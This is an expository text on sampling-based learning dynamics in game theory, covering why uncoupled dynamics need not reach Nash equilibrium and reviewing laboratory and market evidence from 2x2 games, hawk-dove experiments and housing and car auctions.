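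No smooth, deterministic and uncoupled dynamic leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on the combination of all players' reactions, but under an uncoupled rule, one player's reactions cannot depend on another player's payoffs.

In infinite populations, action sampling is smooth, deterministic and uncoupled, so this theorem applies to it. The theorem adds little for small samples, because the stationary states often differ from Nash equilibria anyway. It matters more for large samples, which bring the stationary states close to Nash equilibria without making them stable. In Shapley's game, for example, the only equilibrium loses stability once agents have seven observations.

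Random choices and a short memory make more possible. Consider this rule for a game with at least one pure Nash equilibrium:

1. If both players did the same in the last two rounds, and a player's own action was a best response, she repeats it.
2. Otherwise, she chooses among all her actions at random.

A pure equilibrium that occurs twice in a row is permanent, since both players then repeat it. If any other pair of actions occurs twice in a row, at least one player is not playing a best response and chooses at random. She will eventually change her action, after which both players choose at random and may play an equilibrium twice in a row. Because this chance never disappears, play reaches a pure equilibrium with certainty. The rule is uncoupled and needs only two rounds of memory, but one round is not enough to guarantee convergence in every game.

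The guarantee relies on players searching at random. If both players have ten actions and the game has one pure equilibrium, the chance that random choices hit it twice in a row is 1 in 10,000. Aurell and Karreskog object that players in models of this type can take a very long and somewhat unrealistic path to equilibrium, and that they seem too unsophisticated if they know the game.

Adaptive play is also uncoupled, random and based on a finite memory, but its randomness comes from samples. Without mistakes, agents try only actions that are best responses to some sample, so a cycle of best responses can trap them even if a strict equilibrium exists. Occasional mistakes mean they can escape from every cycle, but also cause them to leave every equilibrium from time to time. The two-round rule avoids both problems because agents search widely when out of equilibrium and stop once they reach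 one.

| Rule | Stays at a strict equilibrium once there | Can remain away from equilibrium forever |
|---|---|---|
| Action or payoff sampling, infinite populations | yes, until a disturbance if it is unstable | yes |
| Adaptive play without mistakes | yes | yes, unless the game is weakly acyclic and samples are small enough |
| Adaptive play with mistakes | no | no, if the game has a strict equilibrium |
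| Two-round search rule | yes | no, if the game has a pure equilibrium |

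## Evidence from experiments and markets

The equilibrium that people reach by sampling depends on how many observations they use and whether they all use the same number, and theory cannot settle either question. The largest laboratory data set covers two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Both sampling rules lead to a single stationary state in these games, so the data show how people respond to opponents but not how they choose between equilibria.

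### Twelve games with one mixed equilibrium

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran twelve 2x2 games with 864 University of Bonn students. Each student played one game for 200 rounds in a fixed role. The students were in 108 separate groups of eight, with four in each role, and a computer randomly rematched them within their group every round. They knew both players' payoffs, and after each round they saw what their opponent had done and earned. They could not take notes.

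In the first game, player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. The two split a fixed total, of which player 1 receives:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 10 | 0 |
| **Player 1: down** | 9 | 10 |

In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 plays up one time in eleven, or about 9 per cent of the time, and player 2 plays right equally often. The students in the role of player 1 came close, playing up 7.9 per cent of the time, but those in the role of player 2 played right 31 per cent of the time.

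Action sampling can explain the difference. Right is the better choice for player 2 if more than one in eleven opponents play up. An agent with 12 observations therefore chooses right if she sees up at least twice. When 9 per cent of opponents play up, 30 per cent of agents choose right, even though left is still slightly better.

The main rival explanation is quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995. It assumes that people know how their opponents behave on average but respond imperfectly. The equilibrium is a stationary state of the logit dynamic with λ = 1/η, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). Players compute the expected payoffs from their opponents' equally noisy behaviour. If λ is zero, they choose uniformly at random.

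If p is the share of up and q the share of left, the conditions for the first game are

- p/(1−p) = exp[λ(11q − 10)],
- q/(1−q) = exp[λ(1 − 11p)].

The next table compares the models' solutions with the observed behaviour. The parameter values are illustrative, and one game is not enough to rank the models.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7.9% | 69.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 9.1% | 90.9% |
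| Action sampling, 12 observations | 9.0% | 70.4% |
| Payoff sampling, 6 trials of each action | 7.1% | 64.3% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 4.3% | 62.8% |

### The corrected comparison

Selten and Chmura's ranking of the models contained computational errors. *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2009) reanalysed the data and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst, while the other four models fit about equally well. Those four are the two sampling models, quantal response equilibrium and impulse balance equilibrium. In impulse balance equilibrium, players drift towards the action that would have paid more and count losses double. The published version, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (2011), reaches the same conclusion.

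In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accept the corrections but dispute the tie. Using a different statistical test, they find that both sampling models fit significantly better than quantal response equilibrium over all 108 groups. None of their comparisons favours quantal response equilibrium, though they admit that the tests do not strongly separate the four models. The data therefore provide good evidence against Nash equilibrium but only weak evidence for sampling rather than noisy responses.

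Arigapudi and colleagues interpret the reanalysis, which also covered older experiments, as showing that samples of 3 to 12 fit best, close to the usual estimates of short-term memory. Selten and colleagues give a wider range, with the four estimates in the published comment running from 1 to 12 observations for action sampling and from 1 to 6 trials for payoff sampling. The estimates of λ run from 0 to 3.62. Selten and colleagues object that some of these estimates rest on very little data, for example from eight groups playing four similar games. They also ask what one can learn about behaviour from parameters that vary so much between simple games.

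A bigger problem for the question of stable mixing is that each estimate assigns everyone the same sample size. A best fit of seven could come from a population in which everyone recalls seven rounds, or from one in which some people rely on the last round and others remember dozens. Under action sampling, the first population would end up at a pure equilibrium of hawk-dove, but the second might not.

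Other games could distinguish the models more sharply. Multiplying all payoffs in the first game by nine raises the share of left predicted by quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1 from 63 to 88 per cent. Action sampling predicts no change, because the best response to every sample stays the same. If one payoff changes gradually, quantal responses also change gradually, while the predictions of the sampling models stay constant until the best response to some sample switches, and then they jump.

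Selten and Chmura also paired each constant-sum game with another that has the same best responses but different payoffs. Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response equilibrium predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair. But students played left 69 per cent of the time in the first game and only 56 per cent in its partner, while up rose from 8 to 14 per cent. Payoff sampling allows for differences within a pair, but with six trials it wrongly predicts that left should be more common in the partner game.

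Matching average behaviour also does not show that individuals sample. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) simulated several learning rules and found that action-sampling learning reproduces the aggregate data. However, self-tuning experience-weighted attraction learning fit individual choices best. This rule gives each action a score that combines the payoffs it earned with those it would have earned. Action-sampling learning predicted round-by-round play no better than the overall frequencies did. This suggests that sampling describes populations better than it describes individuals.

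### Hawk-dove with full information

The most direct evidence on games with several equilibria is the hawk-dove experiment by Oprea and colleagues. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Two hawks earned nothing, two doves earned 9 each, and when a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. Dividing these payoffs by 9 gives the hawk-dove game with g = l = 2/3.

Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. In half of them, everyone played against everyone else. In the other half, the computer divided the students into two populations that played only against each other. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students never learned which one was in use. The computer assigned each student a random action at the start of each period, and students could then switch as often as they liked.

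| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | 67% hawks | one side hawks, the other doves |
| Gap in hawk share between the two groups, end of period | 23 points | about 60 points |
| Total earnings as a share of the maximum, end of period | 55% | 77% |

The 23-point gap in the first column is about what chance would produce in such small groups. In the second column, the groups moved clearly towards separate roles, although the dovish side had a strong reason to resist an equilibrium that paid it 3 while the other side earned 15. The separation was incomplete, with about one dove on the hawkish side and one or two hawks on the dovish side.

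The starting state affected the outcome roughly as monotone dynamics predict. When the random start fell in the rectangle from which these dynamics always lead to the previous period's equilibrium, play returned to that equilibrium about 90 per cent of the time. When it fell in the other equilibrium's rectangle, play reached the two equilibria about equally often. The theory predicts that the starting rectangle decides the outcome completely, so habits from earlier periods evidently also had some influence.

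*Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) used the same payoffs in continuous time but let players meet members of both groups. A player's payoff puts weight κ on the other group and 1 − κ on her own. Play within a group narrows a gap between the groups' shares of hawks, and play against the other group widens it. When κ is above one half, the second effect is stronger and the replicator dynamic leads away from the state in which both groups have 67 per cent hawks. When κ exceeds two thirds, the dynamic leads to a pure equilibrium.

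Play stayed mixed when κ was below one half, and the groups separated well when they met only each other. They separated less at κ = 0.8, where the theory also predicts full separation. In the treatments where the theory predicts mixed play, fewer subjects played hawk than predicted. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, show that noisy best responses predict both deviations. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended the design to 48 variants of these coupled games. The results again largely agreed with the theory, with some systematic deviations.

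### Why these experiments favour monotone dynamics

Small samples had no role in either hawk-dove experiment. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed students the average choice of all their current opponents, so they did not have to estimate the share of hawks from a few encounters. They earned the average payoff against all of these opponents, and anyone who chose the worse action could switch within seconds. In their 2022 working paper, Arigapudi and colleagues say the interface in both experiments favours monotone dynamics.

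The experiments therefore support the claim that people who see current payoffs exactly tend to leave the mixed equilibrium when they belong to separate populations. Concern for fairness or a refusal to back down could have prevented this. But the experiments provide little evidence about people who see only a few opponents.

The payoffs also limit what one can infer about sampling. With g = l = 2/3, action sampling cannot destabilise the pure equilibria when both sides have the same mix of sample sizes and ties go to dove, so students who sampled their opponents' actions could also have separated into roles. Payoff sampling with two trials of each action predicts a mixed state in this game, with 58 per cent hawks on each side, but students who could see their opponents' average behaviour had no reason to rely on two trials.

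An earlier experiment with less continuous play had a different outcome. Oprea and colleagues report that Friedman (1996) had subjects play hawk-dove in two populations for 10 to 16 rounds, with everyone choosing at the same time. Play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent. Oprea and colleagues argue that this may be too few rounds to show long-run behaviour. Simultaneous choices may also have slowed separation, because two populations that see similar histories can switch together and stay alike. Small samples could also explain the result, but the data are not enough to determine which of these explanations are right.

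Unequal positions may make separation easier. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq made one of two competing populations stronger from the start. This reduced the weaker side's loss from miscoordination, and the populations coordinated efficiently more often.

### Mistakes despite full information

People sometimes make wrong choices even when they have exact payoff information. According to Arigapudi and colleagues' 2022 paper, Stephenson (2019) studied attacker-defender games in which the screen showed each participant what every action would earn at that moment. Between 10 and 20 per cent of participants still switched from better-performing to worse-performing strategies.

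However, such mistakes violate monotonicity only in some states. If 15 per cent of revising agents choose the worse of two actions, the share playing the better one falls only when it exceeds 85 per cent. These mistakes can explain why separation in hawk-dove is incomplete, but they do not by themselves keep the two populations behaving alike.

These mistakes also cannot be sampling errors, because the subjects had nothing left to estimate. Quantal response models fit them better. An experiment that gives people small samples will presumably contain both kinds of error, so it is hard to attribute a mixed outcome to sampling alone.

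### Coordination and shared resources

Experiments closer to the sampling models have had more favourable results. Arigapudi and colleagues (2025) report that sampling dynamics predicted 80 per cent of subjects' behaviour in a coordination experiment by Lyu and colleagues (2022). The equilibria in that experiment differed in how much everyone earned. Most deviations came from subjects who chose the action of the better equilibrium while the group was at the worse one, apparently to teach the others to move. They did this mainly in the early rounds and often succeeded.

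The sampling models leave out teaching, in which a player gives up payoff today to influence what others do tomorrow. A player in a population of thousands would have no reason to teach, but in a small laboratory group one persistent person can change what a large share of the others see. Arigapudi and colleagues expect less teaching in larger groups, or in games where the players prefer different equilibria and so have no common goal.

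An accuracy of 80 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing between two actions is right half the time. If most people repeat their previous choice once a convention has formed, a rule that always predicts repetition would also do very well. Sampling can be distinguished from repetition only in cases where a person's sample and her previous action predict different choices.

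The best-known support for payoff sampling comes from common-pool resource games, in which people share a resource such as a fishing ground and each person's catch lowers the return to everyone else's effort. Cárdenas and colleagues (2015) found that payoff sampling fits behaviour in these experiments well. Quantal response equilibrium can fit any one treatment if its parameter λ is chosen to suit, but the best value varies widely between treatments. Payoff sampling fits better when λ has to be the same in all of them. This is one of the clearer results in favour of payoff sampling because it tests whether the same behavioural assumption works in more than one situation.

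### Used cars and Dutch houses

Arigapudi and colleagues also point to two studies of real markets whose findings resemble stable mixing.

Larsen (2021) examined wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. If the highest bid is below the seller's reserve price, the two sides bargain, and about 35 per cent of these negotiations fail. The failures waste 15 to 20 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Larsen suggests that the usual explanation, that neither side knows how much the car is worth to the other, accounts for only a small part of this loss.

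Miscoordination could contribute to the unexplained part, but we cannot infer the cause from a failure rate alone. If we treat a failed negotiation as a meeting of two hawks, a rate of 35 per cent requires 59 per cent hawks on each side. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives this rate when g = l = 0.59, without any sampling. Payoff sampling with two trials gives almost the same rate, 33 per cent, when g = l = 2/3. Without a separate measure of the payoffs, we cannot tell the two explanations apart. Wholesale auctions also fit poorly with a theory about inexperienced traders, since most participants are professionals who should have seen many previous deals.

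Koster and Rouwendal (2024) found that many Dutch home sellers set low list prices. These prices would maximise profit only if sellers discounted the future by up to 50 per cent a year, valuing 150,000 euros in a year's time at about 100,000 today. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that some sellers may instead be relying on a few unrepresentative observations.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. A seller who has already bought another house may need to sell quickly, an estate agent may prefer a fast sale to a high price, and a low list price may attract competing bidders. Sampling also predicts low prices for only some payoffs. In the stable mixed state with g = l = 20/21, poorly informed agents play dove too often, but with g = l = 1/4 they play hawk too often, which would correspond to asking too high a price. So the theory could have explained the opposite finding equally well.

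Neither study measures how many previous deals each trader knows about, and the Dutch data do not distinguish between types of seller. Arigapudi and colleagues mention that Genesove and Mayer (2001) separated owner-occupiers from investors in other data and found systematic differences in their list prices. This comparison helps, but the two groups also differ in wealth, urgency and attachment to the house. A better test would compare otherwise similar sellers who know about different numbers of recent sales, and check whether the less informed make the particular mistakes that small samples produce.

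### An experiment that could test stable mixing

Arigapudi and colleagues propose a laboratory test in which some subjects see how the whole other population behaves while others see only the opponents they meet. Such a test would be informative in, for example, the hawk-dove game with g = l = 0.95, where an agent who sees two opponents plays dove only if both are hawks, while a fully informed agent does so only if at least 95 per cent of opponents are hawks.

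Suppose that 30 per cent of each population see two opponents and the rest see everyone. While the hawk share p is below 95 per cent, all fully informed agents play hawk, so

w(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(1 − p²) = 1 − 0.3p².

This equals p at about 0.81, where the slope is −0.48. The mixed state is therefore stable, and populations that start with half of each side playing hawk converge to it. Changing only the feedback leads to quite different predictions:

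| What subjects see | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the whole other population | one side hawks, the other doves |
| Everyone sees two opponents' actions | one side hawks, the other doves |
| 30% see two opponents, 70% see everyone | 81% hawks on both sides |
| Everyone sees only the payoffs from two trials of each action | 58% hawks on both sides |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. If limited feedback only made people noisier, the two sides should stay mixed at least as easily when everyone has limited feedback as when only some people do. Action sampling predicts that they stay mixed more easily when only some people do, so the comparison could distinguish it from a simple version of quantal responses. The last row tests payoff sampling, which doesn't require agents to differ.

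Keeping the samples small would be difficult, because a subject who sees two opponents per round and remembers them has a sample of twenty after ten rounds. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest changing the game from round to round and reminding subjects only of what their opponent did the last time they played the same game. Many subjects would then rely on that one observation, while a few might remember more, which would produce the mix of sample sizes required for both pure equilibria to be unstable. To test a mixed state that is stable alongside the pure equilibria, the experimenter would also need a suitable starting point, and could create one by assigning the first actions.

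The groups would also have to be fairly large. With 20 subjects on each side, 14 of them fully informed, a given side would have at least 19 hawks by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The fully informed subjects on the other side would then want to switch to dove, and a few such coincidences could start a move towards a pure equilibrium. If small groups failed to stay mixed, that would therefore not refute the theory for large populations.

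None of the hawk-dove or coordination experiments described here varied feedback between subjects in this way. The hawk-dove experiments gave everyone full information, and Selten and Chmura gave everyone the same limited feedback in games with only one equilibrium.
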